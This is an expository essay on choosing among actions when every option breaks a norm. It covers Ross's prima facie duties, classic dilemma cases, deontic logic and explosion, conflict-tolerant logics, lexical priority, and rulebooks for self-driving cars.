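# Choosing when every available action breaks a norm: rankings, costs, defeasible rules and what is still owed afterwards

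## What does it mean for every available action to break a norm?

A norm is a rule or principle that requires or forbids a kind of action, sometimes only under a condition. "Keep your promises" is a norm, and so is an office rule about locking the files at night. Most of the time people can comply with every norm that applies to them. In a norm conflict, every available action, including doing nothing, breaks at least one applicable norm. Philosophers have discussed such conflicts since Plato, and logicians took them up in deontic logic, the study of reasoning about obligation and permission. They have developed several ways to pick the least bad action. One is to rank the norms and protect the highest. Another is to assign a number to each violation and add up the numbers. A third is to work out which norms defeat which others, much as a court decides which of two statutes governs a case.

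An action violates a norm when the norm applies and the action either does what the norm forbids or fails to do what it requires. A conditional norm applies only when its condition holds, so nobody can violate a rule about what to do in a fire until there is a fire. Calling an action a violation in this sense does not imply that it was wrong. A driver who crosses a solid line to avoid a child violates a traffic norm, but few people would say that she acted wrongly. Much of the debate concerns this difference between breaking a norm and acting wrongly, and describing it requires two notions of obligation.

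The distinction between prima facie and all-things-considered obligations comes from W. D. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?* In his example, someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could help the victims of an accident by missing the appointment. Ross thinks that one should help, while still recognising that the promise counts. Keeping it is a prima facie obligation, which means that one ought to do it if the act had no other morally significant feature, but a stronger requirement can override it. An all-things-considered obligation is what one ought to do after weighing every relevant requirement. Ross apologised for the phrase "prima facie" because it suggests a first impression that may be an illusion, whereas he meant a real feature of the situation. The same act of missing the appointment to help tends to be wrong because it breaks a promise and tends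 to be right because it relieves distress.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes a genuine dilemma as a norm conflict in which an agent ought to do each of two actions and can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. If one requirement does override the other, the conflict is an ordinary one and may be easy to resolve. Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory leaves no room for genuine dilemmas. Philosophers began to challenge that assumption only in the last sixty years or so, and some of their opponents reply that such dilemmas are logically impossible.

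How painful a choice is is a poor guide to whether it is a dilemma. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) excludes the case of someone who cannot help everyone in equal need and must choose among them. If none of them has a particular claim on her help, she does not wrong those she leaves unaided, however painful the decision.

### Three cases

The oldest standard example comes from Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates is testing the idea that justice consists in telling the truth and returning what one has received. A friend in his right mind lends someone weapons, then goes mad and demands them back. Socrates and his elderly host, Cephalus, agree that it would be unjust to return them. On the usual reading, a norm to repay debts conflicts with a norm to protect people from harm, and the second clearly takes priority. The borrower can also return the weapons later, once the owner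 has recovered. The case is therefore a norm conflict but not a genuine dilemma. A few lines later, however, Socrates gets Polemarchus to agree that the deposit is still "due to him in a sense". The owner's claim is outweighed but still exists, which is very nearly what Ross would argue about promises.

Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, described a pupil whose choice is much less clear. His elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and his father was inclined to collaborate with the occupiers. His mother lived alone with him and lived only for him. He could stay with her, or leave for England to join the Free French Forces and avenge his brother. Staying was sure to help his mother, but leaving might achieve nothing, since he could end up stuck in a camp in Spain or filling in forms in an office. Sartre found none of the available advice decisive. Under Christian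 doctrine the pupil should love his neighbour, but that could mean his mother or his fellow fighters. Under Kant's ethics he should treat people as ends, but either choice risks treating someone as a means. He couldn't decide by the strength of his love for his mother either, because only staying with her would prove how strong it was. Sartre told him, "You are free, therefore choose".

Later writers usually cite Sartre's student as a man with two binding obligations. Sartre drew a somewhat different lesson, that no general rule could tell the student what he ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory that gives no answer in a case as having "gaps", a word it takes from the philosopher Thomas Hill. A theory that generates a dilemma instead requires two incompatible actions. A further or more precise norm might fill a gap, but an agent facing two incompatible requirements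 needs a way to decide which to break.

The third case is from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live and which will die. If she refuses, both will die. That threat gives her a compelling reason to choose, but no help in choosing between the children. Unlike the other two cases, hers has the same norm on both sides of the conflict. Plato's borrower can say that preventing harm matters more than repaying a debt, but Sophie has no second norm to appeal to, and a norm cannot override itself. Philosophers call such cases symmetrical, and they are the hardest for anyone who hopes to resolve every conflict by ordering the norms.

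### How conflicts differ

In an obligation dilemma, the agent ought to do each of several actions but can do only one. In a prohibition dilemma, norms forbid everything she can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Sartre's student as an example of an obligation dilemma and Sophie as an example of a prohibition dilemma. But Sophie also has an equally strong reason to save each child, so her case can also be described as a conflict between two obligations.

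The label matters because opponents of dilemmas often reply to symmetrical cases with the disjunctive account, which holds that the agent's only all-things-considered obligation is to do one thing or the other. This sounds natural when a rescuer can reach only one of two drowning people, since few would accuse her of wrongdoing whichever one she saves. Some philosophers find it less convincing when a norm forbids each option. Similarly, Peter Vallentyne has argued that plausible principles of deontic logic may rule out obligation dilemmas but not prohibition dilemmas.

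A conflict between requirements is called "epistemic" if one of them prevails but the agent does not know which, and "ontological" if none prevails. Everyone accepts that epistemic conflicts occur, but only an ontological conflict would be a genuine dilemma. Sartre's student could be facing either kind. He may be torn only because he cannot foresee the consequences. If he knew that he would make a real difference to the war, the obligation to fight would prevail, and if he knew that he would make none, his mother's need would. Or the two obligations might weigh the same even if he knew all the facts. His hesitation does not show which kind of conflict he faces, because an agent can be unsure which requirement prevails even when one does.

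Ross would have expected people to hesitate even if there were no genuine dilemmas. He thought the general principles of duty were self-evident, but that a judgement about what to do in a particular case is never more than a considered opinion, and that acting on it carries a moral risk. If he is right, indecision is widespread and is poor evidence for genuine dilemmas. Sophie's case is better evidence, because it is hard to think of a further fact that would settle it, except a morally relevant difference between her children.

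Conflicts also differ in who caused them. Someone who makes two promises, knowing that she cannot keep both, is to blame for the conflict, whereas Sophie and the student did nothing to create theirs. Alan Donagan denied that the world can impose dilemmas on people, but he accepted that people can create them for themselves. In his view, a moral theory is not flawed if things go wrong after people have disobeyed it. Hill disagreed. Morality, he wrote, calls on imperfect people at each new moment "to decide conscientiously and to act rightly from that point on". Hill's view is more useful to anyone looking for a method of choice, because the woman with two promises still has to act, and blaming her for making the second does not settle which to keep. Her fault may well affect what she owes afterwards to the person she lets down.

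All of this concerns a single agent. McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, discusses cases in which the obligations of two people conflict. In Sophocles' play, Antigone ought to bury her brother, and the ruler Creon ought to prevent the burial in order to keep his word and preserve the peace. Either of them can do what they ought to do, but not both. McConnell argues that such cases are a different and less serious problem for moral theory. They also fall outside the definition of a norm conflict, as long as each person has an available action that breaks none of their own norms.

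### Rules that are consistent and still collide

A set of norms can be consistent even if the norms sometimes demand incompatible actions, as the American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus showed in 1980. Logicians call a set of sentences consistent if all of them could be true together. Marcus similarly defined a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all the circumstances of that world. McConnell applies this definition to a promise to meet a student and a duty to help an accident victim. The two may conflict today, but they never do in a world where nobody has an accident on the way to an appointment, so the theory behind them is consistent.

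Marcus's test is lenient. A rule to always stay silent and a rule to speak once a day would fail it, since nobody could obey both in any world. Most sets of norms that people take seriously will pass, because one can nearly always imagine a world in which they don't conflict. Marcus therefore answers the charge that a person who accepts conflicting norms must be contradicting herself, but this does not help that person decide what to do.

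McConnell illustrates this with a criminal defence attorney who must keep her client's disclosures confidential and must also be candid with the court, which includes telling it when her client commits perjury. She could do both if her client told the truth, but knowing that doesn't help her decide what to do when the client has just lied under oath. McConnell suspects that this lack of guidance troubled Kant, Mill and Ross more than any fear that dilemmas would make their theories inconsistent.

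### The counsellor

An invented case with a little more structure makes it possible to compare methods on the same facts. A counsellor learns from a client that he means to hurt his brother. Four norms apply to her, listed here from the most important to the least:

- n1: warn people who are in danger.
- n2: keep confidences.
- n3: keep promises. She has promised the client that she will tell nobody without asking him first.
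- n4: contact outsiders only through the office. The office is closed.

The counsellor can stay silent, warn the brother, or tell only a colleague, who cannot reach the brother. A real counsellor might call the police or go back to the client, but the case excludes both by stipulation so that every remaining option breaks a norm.

| Action | n1 warn | n2 confidence | n3 promise | n4 office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
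| Stay silent | breaks | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Warn the brother | keeps | breaks | breaks | breaks |
| Tell only the colleague | breaks | breaks | breaks | keeps |

Every row contains a violation, so this is a norm conflict. The four norms are still consistent in Marcus's sense, because the counsellor could have warned the brother without breaking any of them if the client had agreed to the warning and the office had been open.

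Telling the colleague breaks n1, as silence does, along with two other norms, and it doesn't help the brother. A method that recommended it would need a very good explanation. The serious choice is between silence, which breaks only n1, and the warning, which breaks n2, n3 and n4. The ranking puts n1 above each of the other norms individually but leaves open whether the three together can outweigh it, and the methods disagree on that point. It also matters how one counts the norms, since n2 and n3 both forbid almost the same thing, telling the client's secret, on different grounds, and n4 is a rule of office procedure that hardly seems to belong in the same count as a threat of violence.

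The counsellor may not face a genuine dilemma either. If n1 overrides the other three norms, then, as with Plato's borrower, it is clear what she should do, though she is left with an unmet obligation. She partly created the conflict by promising to tell nobody, which she did not have to do. But that does not mean she did wrong, unless she should have foreseen a secret of this kind.

Which of the three actions she should choose is one question, and what she still owes afterwards, and to whom, is another. Even if warning the brother is the best thing she can do, it means giving away a confidence, breaking her word and going around her office. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* allows that a person who did the right thing in the circumstances might owe an apology without having done anything wrong. If so, knowing what she should choose does not automatically tell us what she owes afterwards.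 Philosophers use the term "moral remainder" for whatever an agent fittingly feels or still owes because of a norm she did not meet, even when she chose as well as she could. Guilt might be part of it, though philosophers dispute whether guilt would also show that she did wrong. The part that consists of duties, such as to explain, apologise, compensate or prevent a repetition, is her residual duty. After a warning, she would owe it first of all to the client. If silence were the best choice, she would owe it to the brother.

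## Can logic rule such situations out?

Some philosophers hold that genuine dilemmas are logically impossible. If they are right, Sophie and Sartre's student cannot be under two incompatible obligations, even if they seem to be, and any theory that implies otherwise is incoherent. The argument relies on standard deontic logic, which grew out of G. H. von Wright's work in the early 1950s.

### Standard deontic logic

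The system adds one symbol, O, to ordinary logic. "OA" means that the agent ought to do A, or that A ought to be the case. An act is forbidden if the agent ought not to do it (O¬A), and permitted if it is not forbidden (¬O¬A). In Gabbay, Horty and colleagues' *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2013), Risto Hilpinen and Paul McNamara trace these definitions to the fourteenth century. Many philosophers of that time treated obligation as a kind of necessity, and Leibniz later described the obligatory as "what is necessary for a good person to do".

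Modern logicians make the comparison precise with possible worlds. A statement is necessary if it is true in every possible world, and obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, meaning a possible world where everything is as it ought to be. The system assumes that there is at least one ideal world, which rules out dilemmas. If the student were obliged both to stay with his mother and to leave to fight, he would do both in every ideal world. There is no possible world in which he does both, so the two acts cannot both be obligatory.

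This argument won't persuade anyone who believes in dilemmas, because they deny that the student has an ideal option. Opponents of dilemmas therefore usually argue from four principles of the system, each with some appeal of its own. Here ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", → "if … then" and ◇ "it is possible that".

- **Deontic consistency:** no act is both obligatory and forbidden. OA → ¬O¬A.
- **Inheritance:** whatever an obligatory act necessitates is obligatory too. If A necessitates B, then OA → OB.
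- **"Ought implies can":** an agent ought to do only what she can do. OA → ◇A.
- **Agglomeration:** an agent who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. (OA ∧ OB) → O(A ∧ B).

Without such principles, there is no contradiction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, even "he ought to stay" and "he ought not to stay" do not contradict each other. The contradictory of "he ought to stay" is "it is not the case that he ought to stay".

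### Two ways to derive a contradiction

Let A mean that the student stays with his mother and B that he leaves to fight. Suppose that he faces a genuine dilemma. The argument from inheritance goes as follows.

1. He ought to stay: OA.
2. He ought to leave: OB.
3. He cannot do both: ¬◇(A ∧ B).
4. So leaving necessitates not staying (from 3).
5. So he ought not to stay: O¬A (from 2 and 4, by inheritance).
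6. But it is not the case that he ought not to stay: ¬O¬A (from 1, by deontic consistency).

Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other. The argument from agglomeration begins with the same three lines and then takes a different route.

4. He ought to stay and leave: O(A ∧ B) (from 1 and 2, by agglomeration).
5. So he can stay and leave: ◇(A ∧ B) (from 4, by "ought implies can").

This time line 5 contradicts line 3. Both arguments are valid, so anyone who accepts dilemmas must give up at least one principle from each.

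Most of the debate has been about agglomeration, perhaps because of Bernard Williams's influential 1965 essay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this odd, because the principles in the argument from inheritance are more plausibly true by virtue of their meaning. Deontic consistency, for example, follows if whatever is obligatory is permitted and whatever is permitted is not forbidden, and both claims are hard to deny. Even the logician E. J. Lemmon, who believed in dilemmas, conceded that a deontic logic without deontic consistency would contain only truisms and paradoxes.

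The argument from agglomeration has the advantage of covering more cases. In his chapter on normative conflicts in Gabbay and colleagues' handbook, Lou Goble notes that the argument from inheritance works only for conflicts between two obligations. Suppose someone has made three promises and can keep any two but not all three. No single promise excludes another, so the argument from inheritance does not apply until agglomeration has combined two of the obligations into one.

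McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, gives two reasons to accept agglomeration, neither of which he regards as conclusive. The first is that it seems natural that someone who ought to do each of several things ought to do all of them. The second is an analogy with necessity, since if A is necessary and B is necessary, then so is A-and-B. The analogy in particular will do little to persuade someone who thinks that obligations, unlike necessary truths, can exclude one another.

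### Which principle should go?

Lemmon (1962) and Roger Trigg (1971) gave up "ought implies can". On their view, the student really ought to do both things, even though he can't. Williams, and later Bas van Fraassen, gave up agglomeration instead. On this view, the student ought to stay for his mother and ought to leave for his country, but he has no obligation to do both, which would be impossible. This proposal is more modest, since he could still meet either obligation on its own.

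Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman keep all the principles and reject the possibility of dilemmas. They regard the principles as conceptual truths, so any case that seems to violate them must be misdescribed. One requirement may override the other. If neither does, as in Sophie's case, Zimmerman applies the disjunctive account.

McConnell sides with the opponents of dilemmas. In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, Isabella, a nun, can save her brother from execution only by sleeping with the ruler who condemned him. A believer in dilemmas will ask what she ought to do if this is not one. McConnell replies that opponents don't have to know, just as a historian can believe that one of two rival hypotheses is correct without knowing which. This is a fair answer for Isabella, whose two obligations differ in kind and could well differ in weight, but it is less convincing for a symmetrical case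 such as Sophie's.

Dilemmas are inconsistent with certain logical principles, but that inconsistency alone doesn't show whether to reject the dilemmas or the principles. If neither side has any other argument, the result is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "a mere standoff". Defenders of dilemmas therefore need independent reasons to reject a principle. The two principles that philosophers most often question on other grounds are "ought implies can" and inheritance.

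Doubts about inheritance are very old. Stephen Langton, who died in 1228, observed that if a man visits his sick father, then the father is necessarily sick. Langton was writing about what a person wills, but the point also applies to what a person ought to do. The man ought to visit his sick father, but it hardly follows that his father ought to be sick. In a more recent puzzle, Ross' paradox, someone ought to post a letter. If she posts it, then necessarily she posts it or burns it, so by inheritance she ought to post it or burn it.

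These are good reasons to doubt inheritance as a general principle, but they give the defender of dilemmas only limited help. The argument against dilemmas uses inheritance only to get from "he ought to leave" to "he ought not to do what would prevent his leaving". Someone could agree with Langton about the sick father and still find that step compelling.

### Deontic explosion

Giving up a principle may remove the contradiction and still leave a useless logic. Lemmon's proposal has this problem when someone both ought to do A and ought not to do A. He kept agglomeration and inheritance, which make "ought implies can" and deontic consistency equivalent, so he had to give up both.

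1. OA and O¬A.
2. So O(A ∧ ¬A) (by agglomeration).
3. In classical logic a contradiction entails everything, so A ∧ ¬A necessitates B, whatever B is.
4. So OB (by inheritance).

Everything is therefore obligatory. If the student ought to stay and ought not to stay, then he also ought to inform on his neighbours and ought not to. Logicians call this result deontic explosion. It also occurs in the full standard system, where the conflict contradicts deontic consistency and anything follows from a contradiction. But the four steps above use neither deontic consistency nor "ought implies can", so dropping those two principles does not prevent the explosion.

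Explosion is a more serious problem than the original contradiction. Someone who believes in dilemmas thinks there are some hard cases in a moral life that otherwise makes sense. If a single conflict made everything obligatory, she could no longer distinguish what she ought to do from what she need not do. Some logicians respond by revising step 3, so that contradictions no longer entail everything. Most would rather change the deontic principles than the underlying logic.

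### A logic that tolerates conflict

The best-known logic that allows conflicts without explosion is Brian Chellas's minimal deontic logic, developed in the 1970s. It keeps inheritance and "ought implies can" but drops agglomeration and deontic consistency. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) describes the semantics of Chellas's logic, which replaces the single set of ideal worlds with a looser structure.

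A proposition, in this semantics, is the set of worlds in which it is true. Each world *w* comes with a collection N(*w*) of propositions, which one can think of as everything required at *w*. OA is true at *w* exactly when the set of A-worlds belongs to N(*w*). Chellas imposed two conditions on the collection:

- The empty set is never in N(*w*), so nothing impossible is obligatory.
- If a set is in N(*w*), so is every larger set that contains it. This gives inheritance, because if A necessitates B then the B-worlds include all the A-worlds.

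There is no condition that the overlap of two sets in N(*w*) must also be in N(*w*). That condition would give agglomeration.

Suppose the student has three possible futures: he stays, he leaves, or he does neither and hides in the countryside. Let N contain every set that includes the future where he stays or the future where he leaves. Then he ought to stay and he ought to leave. He also ought not to stay, because the set {leaves, hides} includes the future where he leaves. But he has no obligation to do both, since he stays and leaves in no future and the empty set is not in N. He also has no obligation to hide, since the set {hides} includes neither of the other futures. So his obligations conflict, but there are still things he has no obligation to do.

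Goble describes several ways to make philosophical sense of conflicting obligations. One is to allow more than one standard of what is ideal and count an act as obligatory if at least one standard requires it. A conflict is then a disagreement between standards, such as those of family and country. Another uses a single ranking of worlds from better to worse but allows some worlds to be incomparable. If all worlds were comparable, agglomeration would return and conflicts would disappear. On this reading, believing in genuine dilemmas means believing that there are pairs of outcomes where neither is better and the two are not equally good.

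### What Smith ought to do

So far it may look as though dropping agglomeration costs nothing. The standard counterexample is about a man called Smith. The law of his country requires him to fight in the army or perform alternative national service, and his religion forbids him to fight. It seems obvious what follows:

- Smith ought to fight or serve: O(F ∨ S).
- Smith ought not to fight: O¬F.
- Therefore Smith ought to serve: OS.

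With agglomeration, the two premises combine into an obligation both to fight or serve and not to fight. Meeting it necessitates serving, so by inheritance Smith ought to serve. The proof fails in Chellas's logic. Suppose Smith can fight, serve or do neither. His legal obligation puts the set {fights, serves} into N, and his religious one puts in {serves, does neither}. The set {serves} contains neither of these sets, so nothing in the semantics puts it into N. The logic therefore doesn't imply that Smith ought to serve, even though he could easily meet both obligations by serving.

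The example also counts against a popular way of explaining conflicts away, which is to treat "ought" as ambiguous, so that Smith legally ought to do one thing and religiously ought to do another. On that view, the conclusion that he ought to serve would not follow either, because neither the law nor his religion requires it on its own. If he ought to serve, it is in a sense of "ought" that covers both.

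An obvious repair is to allow agglomeration only when the agent can do both things, which would combine Smith's two obligations but not the student's. Goble shows that this still allows a slightly weaker form of explosion. Suppose OA and O¬A, and let B be anything possible. By inheritance, O(A ∨ B) and O(¬A ∨ B). The agent can satisfy both by doing B, so the restricted rule lets them combine. But "A or B" and "not-A or B" are both true only if B is true, so OB follows. Everything possible is therefore obligatory, including the student's violin lessons.

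In *Normative conflicts and the logic of 'ought'* (2009), Goble assessed a range of conflict-tolerant logics against three criteria of adequacy, found that all of them fell short, and proposed a new one designed to meet all three. In the handbook chapter, his criteria are that a logic should treat conflicts as consistent, avoid explosion or anything like it, and plausibly explain why arguments like Smith's seem valid. The proposals discussed so far, and one that Goble developed, fare as follows.

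| Proposal | Conflicts consistent? | Avoids explosion? | Explains Smith? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the standard system | no | no | yes |
| Drop "ought implies can" and consistency (Lemmon) | yes | no | yes |
| Drop agglomeration and consistency (Chellas) | yes | yes | no |
| Agglomerate only compatible obligations | yes | no | yes |
| Restrict inheritance (Goble) | yes | yes | with an added premise |

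Goble lets an obligation pass from an act to what it necessitates only if the act is permitted, that is, only if there is no obligation not to do it. This blocks the explosion proof at its last step, because a contradictory act is never permitted in his system. In Smith's case, the logic needs the further premise that he is permitted to serve instead of fighting. This premise seems harmless, since anyone who tells the story takes it for granted.

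But Goble's logic fails on a slightly harder case. Roberts ought to pay his federal taxes and register for national service. He also ought to leave his taxes unpaid and volunteer to help the homeless. He cannot satisfy both obligations, but it seems clear that he ought to register and that he ought to volunteer, since the conflict concerns only the taxes. The logic cannot derive both conclusions. When two obligations conflict, at least one of them requires something that is also forbidden, and inheritance no longer applies to that one. Goble has since become less optimistic about these logics, and admits that there is little reason to accept the restriction except that it works.

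Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012), in *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance*, raise a more practical objection. Someone who uses Goble's logic has to add the permissions by hand. To know which ones are safe to add, she must already have worked out where the conflicts are, and if she permits an act that turns out to be forbidden, she creates a contradiction, from which everything follows. They instead presume that obligations do not conflict unless the premises show otherwise. When the premises contain no conflict, the resulting logic gives exactly the same conclusions as the standard system, so "Smith ought to serve" follows without any extra premise. However, conclusions become provisional, because a new premise may reveal a conflict and force the reasoner to withdraw some of them.

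### Good reasoning without proof

It may be a mistake to expect a logic to do all of this. In *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting Obligations*, Nair argues that no deontic logic can do it, if a logic is a theory of when the truth of some premises guarantees the truth of a conclusion. He compares Smith's case with a simpler one: drivers ought to drive at less than fifty miles per hour, so they ought to drive at less than a hundred. This inference looks impeccable, and it has the same form as the step from "ought to do A" to "ought to do A or B", since driving at less than a hundred means driving either at less than fifty or at a speed from fifty up to a hundred.

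Put the two patterns together and explosion returns:

1. OA and O¬A.
2. So O(A ∨ B) (from OA, as in the speeding case).
3. So OB (from O¬A and O(A ∨ B), as in Smith's case).

One could block the proof only by forbidding the reasoner to use line 2 as a premise for line 3, or by letting the extra premise in line 1 invalidate an inference that was valid without it. A logic in Nair's sense allows neither. It satisfies cut, which means that a conclusion drawn from some premises can be used with them to draw further conclusions, and monotonicity, which means that adding a premise never invalidates an inference. So any such logic that validates the reasoning in both cases must also validate explosion.

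Nair rejects the attempt to save logic by saying that Smith's argument needs a hidden premise to be good. Much good reasoning is not valid. If a reliable witness tells me that John smokes, I may conclude that he does, although the witness could be mistaken. The inference would be valid only if we added the false premise that reliable witnesses are never wrong. Nair suggests that reasoning about obligations is often like this too.

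His own account builds on John Horty's theory of how reasons give rise to obligations. To reason from a set of obligations, one treats each premise as if there were a good reason for the act it requires. One then finds every consistent group of these acts to which no other could be added without a contradiction. If something follows from at least one of these groups, one may conclude that it ought to be done. Smith's two premises are consistent, so they form a single group, and serving follows from it. If the only premises are OA and O¬A, there are two groups with one member each, and an unrelated B follows from neither.

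This differs from a logic because premises count for more than conclusions drawn along the way. Nair illustrates the difference by supposing that Smith comes from a family with a strong military tradition and so also has a filial duty to fight. His obligations now conflict, but the law still requires him to fight or serve, and he may still conclude that he ought to serve. Without that law, he could infer from his filial duty that he ought to fight or serve, but he could not then conclude that he ought to serve. This seems right, because the law is a separate requirement that he can meet by serving, whereas the obligation he inferred exists only because he ought to fight.

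The account has drawbacks too. Some logicians regard reasoning of this kind as unstable, because the conclusions one may draw depend on which beliefs one counts as premises. Goble had already objected in 2005 that an account which does not make Smith's argument valid offers only a weaker substitute. Nair replies that we are surest that the reasoning is good, and that its validity was only a hypothesis to explain this. His reply is more convincing than the objection, because the filial example shows that the premises "Smith ought to fight or serve" and "Smith ought not to fight" could both be true while the conclusion that he ought to serve is false. This would happen if the first premise were true only because Smith ought to fight. If Nair is right, we don't need anything stronger than the weak logics of the 1970s.

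That makes it hard to rule out dilemmas by logic alone. Opponents can show that dilemmas contradict the standard principles, but there is a consistent logic without those principles, and the best objection to it may be an objection to asking too much of logic. Defenders cannot prove their case by logic alone either. A consistent logic in which OA and O¬A are both true does not show that anybody has ever been under both obligations, just as a consistent geometry of curved space does not show that space is curved. Logic can establish what each position commits its holders to, but whether Sophie's situation justifies giving up agglomeration is an ethical question.

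A logic that tolerates conflicts does not help anyone choose either. In Chellas's logic, the counsellor ought to warn the brother, but since she ought to tell no one what she was told in confidence, she also ought not to warn him. Both obligations stand, and the logic does not even imply that warning the brother is better than telling only the colleague. Engesser and Ciabattoni use a fragment of this logic to help autonomous systems make decisions, but they have to add weights to the norms to get a recommendation.

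## Does a strict ranking of norms identify the least bad action?

The counsellor can rule out telling only the colleague before she decides which norms matter most, because it breaks the one norm that silence breaks and two others. Under comparison by set inclusion, one action is worse than another if it breaks every norm the other breaks and at least one more. This principle is hard to dispute when violations do not come in degrees, because the worse action has every fault of the better one and a further fault.

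Set inclusion does not rank silence against the warning, because neither option's set of violations contains the other's. This would be true whether the warning broke one rule of office procedure or a hundred.

Counting ranks actions by how many norms they break, so silence, which breaks one, beats the warning and telling only the colleague, which break three each. Counting agrees with inclusion wherever inclusion gives a verdict, and it settles every other case except ties. But it gives every norm the same importance, and its results depend on how the norms are drafted. If the office handbook merged n2 and n3 into a single rule against disclosure, the warning would break only two norms. If it also split n1 into a duty to warn, a duty to report threats and a duty to protect third parties, silence would break three and lose to the warning, even though the brother would be in the same danger.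 Neither change affects the verdict by inclusion, which still rules out telling only the colleague.

### Lexical priority

Unlike those two methods, lexical priority uses the order of the counsellor's list. Each action's violations are written as a vector, a row of numbers with the most important norm first, where 1 means the action breaks the norm and 0 means it keeps it. Two actions are compared at the first place, reading from the left, where their vectors differ. The action with the lower number there is better, whatever the numbers further to the right.

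| Action | Vector (n1, n2, n3, n4) | Number of violations |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the brother | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Stay silent | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Tell only the colleague | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 3 |

The warning is best on the first entry, so the strict ranking puts it first. Silence and telling the colleague tie on that entry, and silence is better on the second. The ranking therefore agrees with counting and inclusion that telling the colleague is worse than silence, but it places the warning above silence, whereas counting does the opposite. The warning would stay first however many lesser norms it broke. Steep enough violation costs can give the same result for a finite list of yes-or-no norms.

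Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, introduced "lexical" as a shorter word for "lexicographical", after the order of words in a dictionary. He was ranking principles for a society's basic institutions, and he put equal liberty before the principle that governs economic and social inequalities. In his definition, a principle comes into play only once the earlier ones "are either fully met or do not apply". This wording causes trouble in a norm conflict. Suppose nobody can reach the brother, so every action breaks n1. Taken literally, the definition would then prevent n2 from coming into play, and the counsellor would have no reason to prefer silence to gossiping with her colleague. Comparing vectors avoids this, because actions that break the top norm equally are then compared on the next one.

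Rawls could use the stricter wording because he assumed that a society can satisfy the principle of equal liberty. He also saw that a ranking works only if the earlier principles have limited application and make definite demands that people can meet. If the principle of utility came first, he noted, the later principles would have no effect. The counsellor's list would have the same weakness if n1 were "make people in danger as safe as possible". She could nearly always do a little more for the brother's safety, so her actions would hardly ever tie on n1, and confidences would hardly ever count.

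Rawls wanted a ranking because people who balance principles by intuition balance them differently. If they cannot explain their weights, he wrote, "the means of rational discussion have come to an end". A ranking removes the need for weights, but someone must still justify the order. *A Realistic View on Normative Conflicts* (2020) proposes a logic in which a conflict stays unsolved unless the norms come from sources that can be compared using a codified hierarchy. This works when a statute conflicts with an office rule, but it does not help Sartre's student, since no code ranks duties to a mother against duties to a country.

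### Tiers and partial orders

Few people could rank all their norms from most to least important. The counsellor may be sure that responding to a threat of violence matters more than anything else on her list without knowing whether keeping confidences matters more than keeping promises. She could put norms of similar importance in the same tier, or leave some pairs unranked.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues worked out a method that allows both, for self-driving cars that the company nuTonomy was developing. In Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, a "rulebook" is a set of rules with an order of priority that may be incomplete. The order on rules yields an order on outcomes as follows:

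- Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a strictly higher rule that *x* violates less.

Only a better result on a higher norm excuses a worse result on a lower one. If the norms are ranked in a single line, this gives lexical priority. Otherwise, some outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other.

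The counsellor needs only a small part of her ranking to reach a verdict. The warning does worse than silence on n2, n3 and n4 but better on n1, so it is the better action as long as n1 outranks each of the other three, whatever their order among themselves. But she does need all three comparisons. If she leaves the office rule, n4, unranked against n1, nothing excuses its breach, and the warning becomes incomparable with silence. Even a minor norm can prevent a verdict if it is left unranked, so anyone who uses the method has to rank the trivial norms explicitly.

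Doing better on one rule does not make up for doing worse on another of equal rank. So if all the rules share one rank, *x* is at least as good as *y* only if it does no worse on any of them. For yes-or-no norms, this is set inclusion again. Censi and colleagues also allow the user to merge rules of equal rank into one score, for example by adding them with positive weights. If the norms are yes-or-no and the weights are equal, this means counting the violations in the tier.

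Suppose the counsellor puts n1 and n2 together in the top tier. If she doesn't merge violations within the tier, silence and the warning are incomparable, because each breaks one of the two norms. If she counts violations within the tier, the two actions tie at one each, the comparison moves down to n3, and silence ranks as less bad. Moving confidentiality up one place has then reversed the verdict, even though nobody claims it matters more than the brother's safety.

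Censi and colleagues prove two properties of the order on outcomes. First, it is transitive, so an outcome that matches or beats a second one also matches or beats everything that the second one does. Second, adding a priority between two unranked rules never reverses an existing strict preference, nor does adding a new rule below all the others. The counsellor can therefore start with the comparisons she is sure of and add others later. But inserting a new rule higher up may overturn verdicts she has already reached.

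### Rulebooks on the road

The engineers wanted to specify what a car should do when it has to violate a rule, so their rules measure degrees of violation. If a speed limit could only be "kept" or "broken", a car that had to exceed it would have no reason to slow down again quickly. They suggest measuring how long the car stays above the limit, or multiplying that time by the car's maximum speed over the limit. A rule against hitting people can measure the kinetic energy that a collision would transfer to their bodies. The engineers also rule out no outcome in advance, since every available outcome may be terrible and the car must still do something.

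Measuring violations by degree brings back Rawls's worry about top principles that leave the lower ones no role. If every centimetre of extra distance from an obstacle counted, two paths would almost never tie on clearance. The engineers' clearance rule avoids this by measuring only how far a path falls short of a required distance. Every path that keeps at least that distance scores zero, so these paths tie and the choice between them can depend on the lower rules.

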